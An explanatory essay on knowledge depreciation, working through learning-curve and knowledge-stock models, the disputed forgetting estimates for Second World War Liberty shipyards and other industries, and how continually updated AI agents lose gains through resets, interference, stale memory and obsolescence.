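# Knowledge depreciation and whether the gains of continually updated AI agents last

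## What does it mean for knowledge to depreciate?

Knowledge depreciation is the loss, over time, of know-how that a producer gained through experience. The idea comes from studies of manufacturing, where researchers saw that factories get better at making a product as they make more of it, and then asked whether the improvement lasts. Some found that much of it disappeared within a year. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are programs that use a trained language model to carry out tasks. These agents increasingly keep notes, procedures and retrained components from one task to the next. If an agent both gains and loses know-how every week, adding up only the gains will overstate how good it has become.

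### The learning curve

A learning curve is the fall in unit cost, or the rise in productivity, as a producer gains experience. In its usual form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of units ever produced doubles. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gave the standard example from aircraft assembly: the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labor as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. As a formula:

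c(x) = a · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, c(x) is the labor that unit x requires, a is the labor for the first unit, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. Doubling x multiplies the labor per unit by 2^(−b), so an "80% curve", where each doubling reduces that labor to 80% of its previous level, has a b of about 0.32. If the first plane on this curve takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the tenth about 47,700. This fits Hirschmann's remark that the tenth plane needed less than half the hours of the first.

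The slope depends on the mix of assembly and machine work. Hirschmann reported the 80% curve where three-quarters of the labor was assembly and the rest machine work, a curve of about 85% where the split was even, and one of about 90% where only a quarter was assembly. Hirschmann's explanation was that people do the learning, so an operation with fewer people has less capacity to learn. But those people included engineers who designed new jigs and staff who looked for bottlenecks, and even a catalytic cracking unit in an oil refinery, which is nearly all machinery, improved along a curve of about 90%. The know-how behind a learning curve may therefore be in a worker's skill, a fixture or a revised procedure, and there is no particular reason to expect these to last equally long.

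### Counting experience net of losses

The x in the formula is a count of everything ever produced, so it cannot fall. The formula therefore implies that a plant that closed for five years and reopened with an entirely new workforce would resume production at the same cost as when it closed.

Aircraft makers knew that this was wrong. They had a word, "scallop", for the bump that appears in the curve after a serious interruption, such as a move to a new building or a halt long enough for people to forget. Once work restarted, Hirschmann wrote, costs dropped quickly back toward the old line. If the plant went over to a new model of aircraft, though, the curve more or less began again, with labor per plane back where it had been for the first plane of the previous type. Hirschmann treated these bumps as departures from the curve, each with its own cause. The alternative is to build forgetting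 into the measure of experience itself:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K is the knowledge stock, the accumulated experience that remains after losses, and q(t) is the output of period t. The persistence λ is the share of the stock that remains after one period, here a month. Cost now depends on K instead of x. If λ equals 1, K is cumulative output, so the ordinary learning curve is the special case with no forgetting. If λ is below 1, a unit made n months ago adds only λ^n as much to K as a unit made today.

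Now let the factory make the same quantity q every month. The stock grows for as long as each month's output exceeds each month's loss, and it stops growing when the two are equal. Writing K* for the level at which that happens, K* = λK* + q, and therefore:

K* = q / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.75, which is about what researchers first estimated for American shipyards in the Second World War, K* is 4q. Even after decades of production, the factory will never hold more than four months' worth of experience. If it starts from nothing, it has 3.87 months' worth by the end of its first year. On an 80% curve, going from one month's worth to four is two doublings, so cost falls to 64% of its first-month level and stays there. If experience were instead measured by total output, the same factory would have 120 months' worth after ten years, and its predicted cost would be 21% of the first-month level.

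The ceiling is very sensitive to λ when λ is close to 1:

| Monthly persistence (λ) | Stock left after a year without output | Ceiling at constant output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 4 months' worth |
| 0.90 | 28% | 10 months' worth |
| 0.95 | 54% | 20 months' worth |
| 0.99 | 89% | 100 months' worth |
| 1 | 100% | none |

At the ceiling, another month at the same pace only replaces the knowledge that was lost. Only a faster pace raises the stock further. Doubling q doubles the ceiling, which lowers unit cost by another 20% on an 80% curve. If a factory with λ = 0.75 halts for six months, it keeps 18% of its stock and its unit cost rises by 74%. Three months after it returns to full output, the cost is still about 15% above its level before the halt, though falling. The equation produces this scallop without any special allowance for interruptions.

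The same loss can be written as a depreciation rate, δ, which is how fast the stock shrinks when nothing is added. In continuous time, δ = −ln λ, so a λ of 0.75 gives a δ of 0.29 a month, and half the stock is gone in about ten weeks.

The equation is crude in two important ways. It removes the same fraction of the stock every month, whatever the knowledge is about and wherever it is held. And however long the factory is idle, the stock shrinks toward zero but never becomes negative, so old knowledge can become worthless in this model but not harmful.

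### What an AI agent carries from one task to the next

Developers make a language model by training it on a vast amount of text. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's output depends on these weights and on its context window, which is the text it is given at that moment, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. A plain language model retains none of this text after the session ends, so what a user explains on Monday does not affect an answer on Tuesday unless somebody puts Monday's text back into the window.

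An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools like a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls tools, delivers an answer or takes an action, and resets. The reset erases what the agent learned during the task, including which tool outputs to trust and which approaches failed. The paper contrasts this with agents whose behavior depends on earlier events, such as a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions for weeks, or a support agent that keeps track of one customer's case across many sessions and several human operators.

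To do that, an agent needs somewhere to store what it keeps. Its base model is the trained model it runs on, before any additions for particular tasks. Its agent state is everything it carries from one task to the next, which can be stored in three places.

The simplest is written memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a current version. The developer provides a directory where Claude can create, read, update and delete files. Claude looks through the directory before it begins a task and opens whatever seems relevant. In the documentation's example, a customer-service ticket comes in, and the directory already holds a file of guidelines for addressing customers and another on refund policies. The feature also gives the model a standing instruction, which includes the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment" and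 a statement that progress it has not written down may be lost.

A library of skills or tools holds procedures, such as a workflow that succeeded, a checklist, or code that the agent can run again or build into something larger. Procedures shape action more directly than facts do, but they also carry assumptions from the circumstances in which the agent first found them useful. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a workflow may work only for one version of a tool or one layout of an interface, and that agents often store it without recording that condition.

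The third place is the model's weights. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the agent's own experience. Often they leave the base model frozen and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to it, most commonly using LoRA. The agent then doesn't have to look anything up, and what it learned may extend beyond the cases it was trained on. However, anyone can delete a wrong line from a text file, while an experience spread across thousands of weights is hard to locate, date or remove.

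### Four ways to lose a gain

An agent that answers refund requests for an online shop might spend an hour working out that one courier's tracking numbers need an extra zero at the front, then lose that knowledge because the session ends before it makes a note. The end of a session is the most common kind of reset, an event that removes or replaces part of an agent. Other kinds include returning to an earlier saved version and changing the base model. The loss happens all at once and can be total for the part of the agent affected.

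Next, the shop fine-tunes the agent on several thousand tickets about its new furniture range. The agent becomes good at furniture but noticeably worse at clothing, although the clothing business has not changed. This is interference, the loss of an old ability because a later update overwrote or distorted what supported it. Researchers know it best from neural networks, where they call the severe form catastrophic forgetting, but keeping knowledge in files does not fully prevent it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a "functional forgetting" in which an old entry remains intact but the agent stops using it because newer entries rank above it in searches.

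Stored knowledge is stale if it was right when the agent wrote it but became wrong because the world changed. For example, the agent recorded in March that customers have thirty days to return a purchase, and the shop cut this to fourteen in June. The note is still intact, so the agent finds it, follows it and gives customers the wrong answer. Ding and colleagues observe that a summary from months ago can even override fresh evidence, since it may match the search better and nothing marks it as expired. The knowledge-stock equation understates this harm, because a stale note can leave the agent worse off than having no note. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that have gone unread for a long time, but this would not catch the note about returns, which the agent reads every day.

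The agent has also built up a long checklist for deciphering blurry photographs of receipts. When the shop moves the agent to a newer base model that reads blurry receipts without help, the checklist is still accurate but no longer makes any difference. Obsolescence is the loss of a gain's value because a newer base model does as well without it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports a real case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers added a step to the surrounding software that cleared the window. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and the step had become, in Anthropic's words, "dead weight". People wrote that workaround, but one that an agent had worked out for itself would have become obsolete too.

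It is debatable whether obsolescence should count as a loss. The shop's customers get service at least as good as before, but the agent's accumulated experience no longer gives it an advantage over the same new model without that experience. This matters for judging whether an agent's experience keeps building on itself, but not for judging how capable AI systems are.

A single λ averages over all of this, and for agents the average may not be very informative. An agent might keep 99% of its stock each month for eleven months, then lose half of it in the twelfth, when a new base model arrives. Its geometric average monthly persistence would be about 0.935, which doesn't match the persistence in any of the twelve months.

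When a company or research group reports that an agent has improved, it usually gives the gain at the time of measurement, which leaves open how much of it lasts. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganizes its memory. Harvey, which builds AI for legal work, uses dreaming to help its agents remember things like workarounds for particular file types and how particular tools behave. Completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests, but the announcement gives no figure for any later date. A software update can make this kind of knowledge outdated, and a better base model can make it unnecessary. Measuring how much of the gain lasts would require comparing the agent, after some months of other work, with the same base model without its memory.

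## How fast did wartime shipyards forget?

The persistence of 0.75 a month comes from American shipyards that built cargo ships in the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge acquired through production "depreciates rapidly". On their estimate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep only 3.2% of its knowledge stock. In 2007, Peter Thompson published new estimates for the same ships, using better records, and found that the yards may have forgotten nothing. The dispute is mostly about what else was changing in the yards while their output rose and fell.

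### The Liberty ships

In 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency in charge of merchant shipping, began a huge expansion of the cargo fleet, based mainly on the Liberty ship. Over four years, 16 yards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships, the largest production run of a single ship design yet. The yards were new and most of the workers had never built a ship, so experience started near zero on a known date. Since the design was standard, a researcher could compare a yard's three-hundredth ship with its first.

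Workers welded large sections together in a prefabrication area, and cranes then lifted the sections onto a "way", the berth where workers assembled and launched the hull. A yard could build only as many hulls at once as it had ways, so economists later used the number of ways to measure a yard's capital.

The working paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) follows one of the largest yards, Calship in Los Angeles, ship by ship. Its first Liberty ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labor, and its last, delivered in May 1944, took 48 days and about 475,000 hours. Across the program, output per worker rose by about 40% a year for three years. Searle, who first documented the increase in 1945, found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output cut the labor per ship by 12% to 24%. The economist Leonard Rapping confirmed the pattern in 1965 with a statistical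 model of 15 yards, and calendar time made no significant difference once the model included cumulative output. In 1993, Robert Lucas called the Liberty data "the best evidence I know of that bears on on-the-job productivity change".

Wartime data also avoid a problem in most studies of learning curves. In an ordinary market, falling prices attract buyers, so low costs may cause high output rather than result from it. In wartime, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, the armed forces ordered what the battlefield required, largely regardless of cost. Orders also rose sharply, leveled off and then fell, and researchers need that rise and fall to estimate forgetting.

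To see why, suppose that a yard's output has long been growing by a fraction g every month. If q is this month's output, adding up the past gives cumulative output X and knowledge stock K as:

X = q(1 + g) / g

K = q(1 + g) / (1 + g − λ)

K and X are both fixed multiples of q, so K is a constant fraction of X whatever the value of λ. With g at 10% and λ at 0.75, K is always 29% of X. A yard that forgets a quarter of its stock every month would then have a learning curve with the same slope as a yard that forgets nothing, and no amount of data would distinguish them. The ratio of K to X changes only when output departs from steady growth, for instance by leveling off or dropping. An estimate of λ therefore depends heavily on the months when this happens, and anything else that changed in those months can distort it.

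### How Argote and colleagues estimated persistence

Rapping had fitted a production function, an equation that relates a yard's output to what goes into it. Argote and colleagues kept the same general form, with monthly data from 13 yards, but replaced cumulative output with the knowledge stock:

q = A · H^α · W^β · K^γ

Here q is a yard's monthly output, H is the hours of labor, W is the number of ways, K is the knowledge stock from earlier months and A is a constant. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. For example, if γ is 0.3, doubling the knowledge stock raises output by 23% with the same labor and ways.

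K can't be read from the yards' records because it depends on λ, which the study set out to estimate. The study therefore tried a range of values for λ, such as 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. For each one, it used the knowledge-stock equation to calculate K for every yard and month from the yards' monthly output. It then fitted the production function using those stocks and measured how closely the result matched the output the yards achieved. The best match was at a λ of about 0.75.

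The search also tests the ordinary learning curve, since K equals cumulative output when λ is 1. If the yards had kept everything they learned, the model should have fit best with λ at or near 1. It fit significantly worse there, so the paper concludes that cumulative output overstates how long learning persists.

The estimate of 0.75 has a margin of error, and other specifications give other values, but most of the stock would still go within a year if λ were somewhat higher. César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, summarizes the 1990 result as a loss of 15% to 25% a month, or a λ between 0.75 and 0.85. At 0.85, a yard would keep 14% of its stock after a year. Even a λ of 0.90, outside that range, would leave only 28%.

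Labor turnover could explain the forgetting, since wartime yards hired and lost workers constantly, and workers who quit take some know-how with them. Argote and colleagues therefore added turnover rates to the equation. If departures caused the forgetting, output should have been lower where turnover was higher, and the estimated λ should have moved up toward 1 once the equation included turnover. Neither happened to an extent that would explain the loss. Departures may still have mattered, because a yard-wide turnover rate counts the loss of a new sweeper the same as the loss of an experienced foreman. But the result leaves the estimate without an obvious mechanism, which is a reason to ask whether the equation was picking up forgetting or something else.

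### How much output does a yard lose?

A yard that has lost 97% of its knowledge stock has not lost 97% of its productivity. Output depends on K raised to the power γ, which is well below 1, so if labor and ways stay the same:

output after the halt / output before = (K after / K before)^γ

The knowledge stock is experience measured in units of production, and the last units added very little to productivity. Losing half the stock undoes one doubling, whether it falls from 100 ships' worth to 50 or from 2 to 1.

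Rapping's regressions give a plausible value for γ. It averaged 0.23 across six of them, which means that doubling experience raised output by about 17%. With that value and a λ of 0.75, a yard that reopened after an idle year would produce 45% of its earlier output with the same labor, so each ship would take 2.2 times as many hours. That fall in output is severe, but much smaller than the loss of stock.

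Rapping's γ comes from a model without depreciation, though, so it is probably too low to pair with a λ of 0.75. If a yard produces the same amount every month for three years and doubles its productivity between the first month and the last, its cumulative output grows 36-fold, and γ must be 0.19 to account for the doubling. With a λ of 0.75, its knowledge stock grows only fourfold, from one month's worth of output to four, so the same doubling requires a γ of 0.50. When knowledge depreciates quickly, each remaining unit must have a larger effect to explain the same productivity gain, so losing it lowers productivity more. The last column below shows γ refitted in this way for each λ.

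| Monthly persistence (λ) | Stock left after an idle year | Output on return, γ = 0.23 | Output on return, γ refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 45% | 18% (γ = 0.50) |
| 0.90 | 28% | 75% | 68% (γ = 0.30) |
| 0.94 | 48% | 84% | 83% (γ = 0.26) |
| 0.97 | 69% | 92% | 92% (γ = 0.22) |

The 18% in the first row looks too low. This yard had doubled its productivity in three years, so 18% of its final output is only 36% of its output in its first month. A yard with finished buildings, working cranes and a proven design would be unlikely to do worse than when it opened. The equation gives this result because its power function drives output toward zero as K approaches zero, even if the yard still has everything it needs to start again. The equation is therefore more believable for slowdowns than for long closures.

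A yard with a low λ also recovers quickly. At steady output, a yard with a λ of 0.75 rebuilds 90% of its maximum stock in eight months, while a yard with a λ of 0.97 takes more than six years.

### What else made the yards faster?

Thompson first questioned how much of the rise in output came from learning. Rapping and Argote and colleagues both measured a yard's capital by its number of ways, which hardly changed after the yard opened, so their equations could not capture the effect of new equipment. The archives show that yards added a great deal of equipment. In early 1941, the Maritime Commission approved $9.1 million for Calship's first 14 ways and supporting facilities. By January 1943 it had approved another $12.9 million for additions such as a larger prefabrication plant, automatic welding equipment and cranes that could lift bigger sections. The yard's capital had more than doubled,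 while the number of ways had gone from 14 to 16.

Differences between yards suggest the same conclusion. In a comparison of seven large yards, the four with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per way, and the other three had 27. But Bethlehem-Fairfield, one of the three less productive yards, had spent more on machinery per way than any of the other six.

Calship added equipment as it built more ships, so cumulative output was, as Thompson put it, "an excellent proxy for the capital stock". An equation that includes cumulative output but omits equipment such as cranes will therefore count the gains from that equipment as gains from experience.

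The cranes may themselves have been a product of experience, since managers who had built twenty ships knew where the bottlenecks were and asked for equipment to relieve them. Thompson answers that the big authorizations closely followed sudden enlargements of the program, such as the one after Pearl Harbor. On January 16, 1942, Calship received a contract for 109 more ships, and on the same day the Commission approved $2.8 million for new facilities. The timing is good evidence of why the money arrived when it did, but weaker evidence of how the yard chose what to buy. The working paper itself cites a vice-chairman of the Commission, Vice Admiral Vickery, who went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better and often suggested new equipment. Some know-how was probably built into the cranes, where it could not be forgotten.

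Ship quality was also changing. A Liberty ship had nearly 600,000 feet of welded joints, and yards offered incentive payments for fast work. More than a tenth of the fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. Thompson attributed the fractures to defective welding and poor supervision. A ship was more likely to crack if its yard had been more productive when it was built. Figures for labor per ship can't distinguish hours saved through skill from hours saved through bad welding.

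The earliest ships also distort the picture. Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, four months after construction of the yard began, when much of the yard was still unfinished. Crews built these early ships without the mass-production methods the yard was designed for. Thompson attributed perhaps half of all wartime productivity growth to the inefficiency of the first dozen or so ships.

In the working paper, capital, quality, technology and how fully the yard used its capacity left almost nothing for learning by doing to explain. The journal version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), is more cautious. It reports that the estimated rate of learning is sensitive to the new capital data, and that part of the yards' gain came at the expense of quality. The journal version is safer to rely on, because a detailed accounting for a single yard can show that equipment mattered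 a lot, but it is difficult to separate its effect exactly from that of experience when both grew together.

None of this settles how fast the yards forgot, because a yard could have learned less than people thought and still have lost what it learned. But omitting equipment from the analysis can make forgetting look faster than it was. Apart from the money to convert Calship to a different type of ship, the authorizations ended in January 1943, and the yard kept delivering Liberties for another sixteen months. If new equipment was the main reason productivity rose, productivity would have climbed while the equipment was going in and leveled off afterwards, even though cumulative output was still growing. A knowledge stock with a λ of 0.75 also levels off after about a year of steady output. Without data on the equipment, the search would therefore yield a low λ even if nobody at the yard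 had forgotten anything.

### Did the yards forget at all?

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) estimated rates of forgetting with data constructed from primary sources at the National Archives. The estimates were much smaller than those of 1990 and "may well be zero". The archival data allowed Thompson to control for which types of ship a yard was building and when. Thompson also tried alternative forms of the learning curve.

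The product mix matters because the yards did not build standard Liberties throughout. Calship built only standard Liberties until April 1943. It then built 30 tankers based on the Liberty design, and its hours per ship varied widely during that period. After the tankers, it built the Victory ship, which was heavier and more complex.

To see how this could look like forgetting, suppose a yard uses 10 million hours a month to deliver 20 Liberties. It moves a quarter of its workers to Victory ships, the first of which won't be ready for months. Deliveries fall to 15 while total hours stay the same, so output per hour appears to drop by 25%. Cumulative output is still rising, so a model without forgetting can't account for the drop. A model with a low λ can, because its knowledge stock shrinks when deliveries fall. The estimated λ would therefore be low even if every welder worked as fast as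 before. Cases like this would push the 1990 estimate of λ down, but how far depends on how well the earlier data separated the types of ship.

Liberty ships became slower to build late in the program. At each of the four largest yards, the last one took more labor than the yard's record ship: 13% more at Bethlehem-Fairfield, about 17% more at Calship and at Richmond's second yard, and 80% more at Oregon. Attributing the whole gap to forgetting would require assuming that only experience affected productivity. Part of the gap is expected, because the record is the best of several hundred ships and the last ship is just one of them. Part may come from yards that were already converting to other work. Forgetting could account for some of the rest, but these totals alone cannot show how much.

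Hidalgo puts Thompson's later estimates at 3% to 6% a month, which corresponds to a λ between 0.94 and 0.97. He says an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is correct at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. These figures conflict less with "may well be zero" than they seem to. After three years of constant output, a yard that loses 3% a month has 22 months' worth of knowledge, while a yard that loses nothing has 36. With Rapping's γ of 0.23, the first yard's output would be only about 10% lower, which is less than the gap between Calship's record ship and its last. A few years of uneven monthly data may not be enough to distinguish a small loss from none.

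Other wartime products give the fast estimate little support. Lafond and colleagues describe an armored car that Ford began making in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September, dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, yet the hours needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. If λ were 0.75, a plant at its maximum stock that halved its output would have lost 29% of that stock after three months, and on an 80% learning curve its labor per unit would have risen by about 12%.

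The armored car is weaker evidence against slow forgetting. Across their larger collection of wartime data, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. A trend that large could hide a modest loss of knowledge. They also cite a study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, where productivity stopped growing once production was scaled down, but they did not find this pattern across their own data. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, the economist Morris Kleiner and two co-authors also question large estimates of forgetting outside the shipyards. They argue that a more thorough production function and more detailed data can explain productivity declines that earlier researchers attributed to forgetting.

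For the Liberty yards, Thompson's estimates deserve more weight than the original one because they use better records of the same ships and deal with a known source of error that would have made forgetting look too fast. A λ of 0.75 is best treated as an extreme case, and a value between 0.94 and 1 is more likely. At constant output, a yard's stock of experience levels off at only four months' worth if λ is 0.75, but at about 17 months' worth if it is 0.94 and about 33 if it is 0.97. At these higher values, a yard in a program as short as the Liberty program would have been learning for most of its life before losses nearly stopped its stock from growing.

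## Did other industries forget as fast, and why?

The best-known case outside shipbuilding is Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Airlines cut their orders in the mid-1970s, Lockheed slowed production, and the labor per plane, which had been falling, began to rise. An ordinary learning curve cannot produce such a rise. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard fitted a knowledge stock to Lockheed's labor records and estimated its persistence at about 0.96 a month. At that rate, 61% of the stock would survive an idle year, and half would be gone after 17 months. This rate of forgetting is much slower than the first estimate for the Liberty yards, and within the range that Thompson later left open for them.

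The fastest estimated rate of forgetting comes from a study of pizza stores. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) followed 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores belonged to one chain but had ten different owners. Unit cost fell significantly as a store gained experience, but the know-how depreciated rapidly. The figure usually quoted from the study is that about 83% of know-how persisted from one week to the next, which leaves 45% after a month and less than 0.01% after a year. At that rate, a store with steady sales would never hold more than six weeks' worth of experience, and one that had been open for ten years would have almost no advantage over one that had been open for a few months.

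Car-parts makers lost know-how too, though slowly. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, measured quality instead of cost, using 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers of one car manufacturer. Each year the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from doing the work and 13% of those from deliberate projects. Gains from improving a production process faded, but gains from quality assurance did not.

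These percentages are shares of the improvement, so they can't be compared directly with a share of the knowledge stock. Suppose each doubling of experience improves quality by the same proportion, and a supplier's experience has doubled four times. Losing 16% of the improvement then undoes about two-thirds of a doubling, which is equivalent to losing 36% of the stock. On those assumptions, the suppliers forgot about as fast as Lockheed did.

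### Where researchers found little or no loss

Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks (2008), in *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, studied seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge" and that the firm learned faster as it gained experience. Depreciation tends to slow learning, since at a steady workload the gains shrink as the stock of knowledge nears its ceiling. The study covers only one firm, and if its workload grew steadily, the data would contain little information about how long knowledge lasts, but the faster learning is still hard to reconcile with rapid forgetting.

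How long learning lasts matters to the US Army when it chooses between one supplier and two. If learning lasts, a company that has built a tank for years has an advantage that a newcomer can hardly match, and splitting the order between two companies slows the learning of both. If learning fades within months, the Army can bring in a second supplier at any time and lose very little. Watkins (2001), in *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, tested the two views on the prices of three armored vehicles: the M-113 personnel carrier, the M-60 tank and the M-1 Abrams tank. Production of the M-113 and M-60 rose for the Vietnam War and dropped after it.

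For the M-113 and the Abrams, the best-fitting persistence was 1, or no forgetting. For the M-60 it was 0, or total forgetting, but this estimate means very little because the M-60's price hardly fell with experience. If the knowledge stock has no effect on price, every value of λ fits about equally well, and which one fits best is a matter of chance.

Watkins also used each model to predict how prices would change from one production lot to the next. The learning curve's predictions had a correlation with the actual changes of 0.61 for both the M-113 and the M-60, and 0.85 for the Abrams. The depreciation model's correlations were 0.25 for the M-113, −0.03 for the M-60 and 0.35 for the Abrams.

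This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a price is not a labor cost and because changes of model accounted for most of the variation in price. Watkins treated each of those changes as a step up or down in the curve. The Abrams tank prices show how much the results depend on such adjustments. In 1997 dollars, the price of a tank fell from $3.5 million in 1979 to under $1.2 million in 1983, but the Army was also changing which components the main contractor supplied, so the early prices are hard to compare. The price of the M1A1 version then rose from $1.31 million in 1985 to $1.38 million in 1991, while the total number of Abrams tanks built nearly doubled. Watkins's fitted curve, on which each doubling cuts the price by 8.6%, implies a fall of about 8% over those years. The last lot was also only 178 tanks, against 840 in 1985. Better equipment on the later tanks, overhead spread over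 fewer vehicles, or some forgetting could explain the higher price, and a curve with enough steps can fit all three effects without separating them.

Watkins also argued against depreciation from experience in Army plants. After a strike or a shortage of materials, the extra hours per vehicle faded with time, and forecasts that assumed full retention could predict to within one production lot when they would disappear. Watkins took the theory of depreciation to mean that lost learning is never recovered, but the knowledge-stock equation predicts recovery once output resumes.

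The estimates that can be converted to a common period are these:

| Setting and study | What the data measure | Persistence | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1011 airliner, Benkard | Labor per plane | 0.96 a month | 61% |
| Pizza stores, Darr and colleagues | Weekly unit cost | 0.83 a week | Under 0.01% |
| Car-parts suppliers, Agrawal and Muthulingam | Quality gains | Under 0.84 a year from doing the work, 0.87 from projects | Under 84%, and 87%, of the gains |
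| Engineering firm, Boone and colleagues | Project data | Close to 1 | Nearly all |
| M-113 and Abrams, Watkins | Price per production lot | 1 | All |
| M-60, Watkins | Price per production lot | 0 | Not meaningful |

### Do people take the knowledge with them?

*Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists several ways organizations can forget: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay. People who stay can also get rusty when they stop practicing.

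Staff turnover alone seems unlikely to explain the pizza stores' low estimated persistence. *Turnover-induced Forgetting* notes that neither the pizza study nor the 1990 shipyard study could establish a link between turnover and lost productivity. A store that replaced its entire staff three times a year would lose about a quarter of them each month. Even if they took everything they knew, and left nothing in the store's habits or layout, monthly persistence would be about 0.75, but the estimate implies 0.45. Either the remaining staff forgot how to make pizza very quickly, or part of what the equation measured was something other than forgetting.

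López and Suñé thought earlier studies had missed the effect because too much time passed between observations. They recorded every shift for a year on a line where workers cut salted codfish with a mechanical saw. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same all year, and the products stayed much the same. About three permanent employees ran the line at first. For the busy season, the company added temporary workers and permanent staff from elsewhere in the plant, bringing the crew to between six and ten. The job needed little technical knowledge, but newcomers worked slowly because they were afraid of the blade. Productivity fell even though the line's cumulative output kept rising.

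López and Suñé measured knowledge as average experience per worker, counted in shifts up to a limit of 100. If three beginners join three workers at the limit, the average drops from 100 to 50 on the first morning, though nobody has forgotten anything. López and Suñé call this forgetting, but "dilution", a word they also use, describes it better. Dilution still matters for the estimates, because a firm can become less productive per worker while it expands. The knowledge-stock equation can't represent this, since in it more output always means more knowledge.

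To separate rustiness from departures, a researcher has to know who did what. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, had such data for ambulance crews who attended injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Earlier studies had given each firm a single stock of experience and a single λ. David and Brachet gave each employee a stock. People who stay keep a share λ of theirs from one period to the next. Of what a former employee knew, the firm keeps a smaller share, θ, which might survive in records or in what colleagues picked up. If newcomers' current experience is worth as much to the firm as anyone else's, the loss on each unit of a leaver's experience splits into two parts:

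1 − θ = (1 − λ) + (λ − θ)

The first part is skill decay, which would have happened even if the employee had stayed. The second is the additional loss from the departure. For example, if λ is 0.98 and θ is 0.94, the firm loses 6% of the departed employee's experience per period, 2 points from decay and 4 from turnover. Researchers with data only on whole firms have to assume that λ and θ are equal, so they treat the experience of someone who quit years ago as if that person were still on the crew.

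David and Brachet found that turnover and skill decay both mattered, and that turnover had twice the effect. One would expect people to matter a great deal in ambulance work. Paramedics quit often because of the stress, the hours and the pay. Dispatchers also send whichever crew is close and available, so a company has little chance to make up for a weak crew by giving it easier cases.

### Knowledge in equipment, routines and records

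Findings from a car assembly plant were very different. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, found that workers were an important channel for the plant's learning but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. One sign of this was that the second shift, which started some weeks after the first, began with a defect rate near the level the first had reached by then, although the second crew had not worked through those weeks. Prior training may account for some of that. But the plant also had systems for measuring and improving productivity, and a fault one worker reported could lead to a process change that helped the next worker at that station.

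If know-how is in the process, it should outlast the people who discovered it. The car-parts suppliers provide the most direct test, because Agrawal and Muthulingam compared knowledge by where the supplier had stored it. Knowledge built into technology depreciated less than knowledge that depended on organizational routines or individual members. A fixture that holds a part at the correct angle still does so after its designer retires. This may also help explain the engineering firm's results, since its work routinely produces drawings and specifications, but its data do not show whether written records made the difference.

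Organizations can also lose knowledge by failing to keep records. The usual example is the piano maker Steinway & Sons, which decided to bring back a discontinued model and found it had no records or blueprints for making it. This is an anecdote and doesn't provide a rate of loss, but it shows a kind of loss that a monthly λ describes badly, since the knowledge could have been missing for years before anyone needed it. Poor records also make the other causes worse, as David and Brachet note. Experienced workers have nothing to refresh their memories with, and new ones cannot read what their predecessors knew.

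A redesign can make knowledge less useful even when none of it has been lost. Late in the L-1011 program, Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter body and a longer range, and Benkard found that experience with the earlier version carried over only in part. How much a redesign disrupts work depends on the size of the change and the experience of the workers. In the Army plants that Watkins observed, moving a hole or changing its diameter made little difference to an experienced machine operator but was likely to disrupt a beginner.

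The effects of these causes shouldn't be estimated separately and added up, because the causes affect one another. Rapid redesign makes turnover less harmful, since a firm loses little when a veteran leaves if new technology has already made the old skills worthless. A plant that builds its know-how into machinery protects itself against turnover but may have more to replace when the product changes.

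### What can pass for forgetting

Changes in scale are a common source of error in estimates of forgetting. Suppose an aircraft plant needs 100,000 hours of labor a month to staff its stations, regardless of output, plus 100,000 hours for each plane. Each plane takes 125,000 hours when the plant builds four a month and 150,000 when it builds two. That is a 20% increase, even though nobody has forgotten anything. By comparison, suppose a plant has no fixed hours, a persistence of 0.96 and an 80% learning curve. If it reaches its maximum stock of knowledge and then halves its output for a year, forgetting raises its labor per plane by only 7%. An analyst who ignored fixed hours could mistake a modest overhead for severe forgetting.

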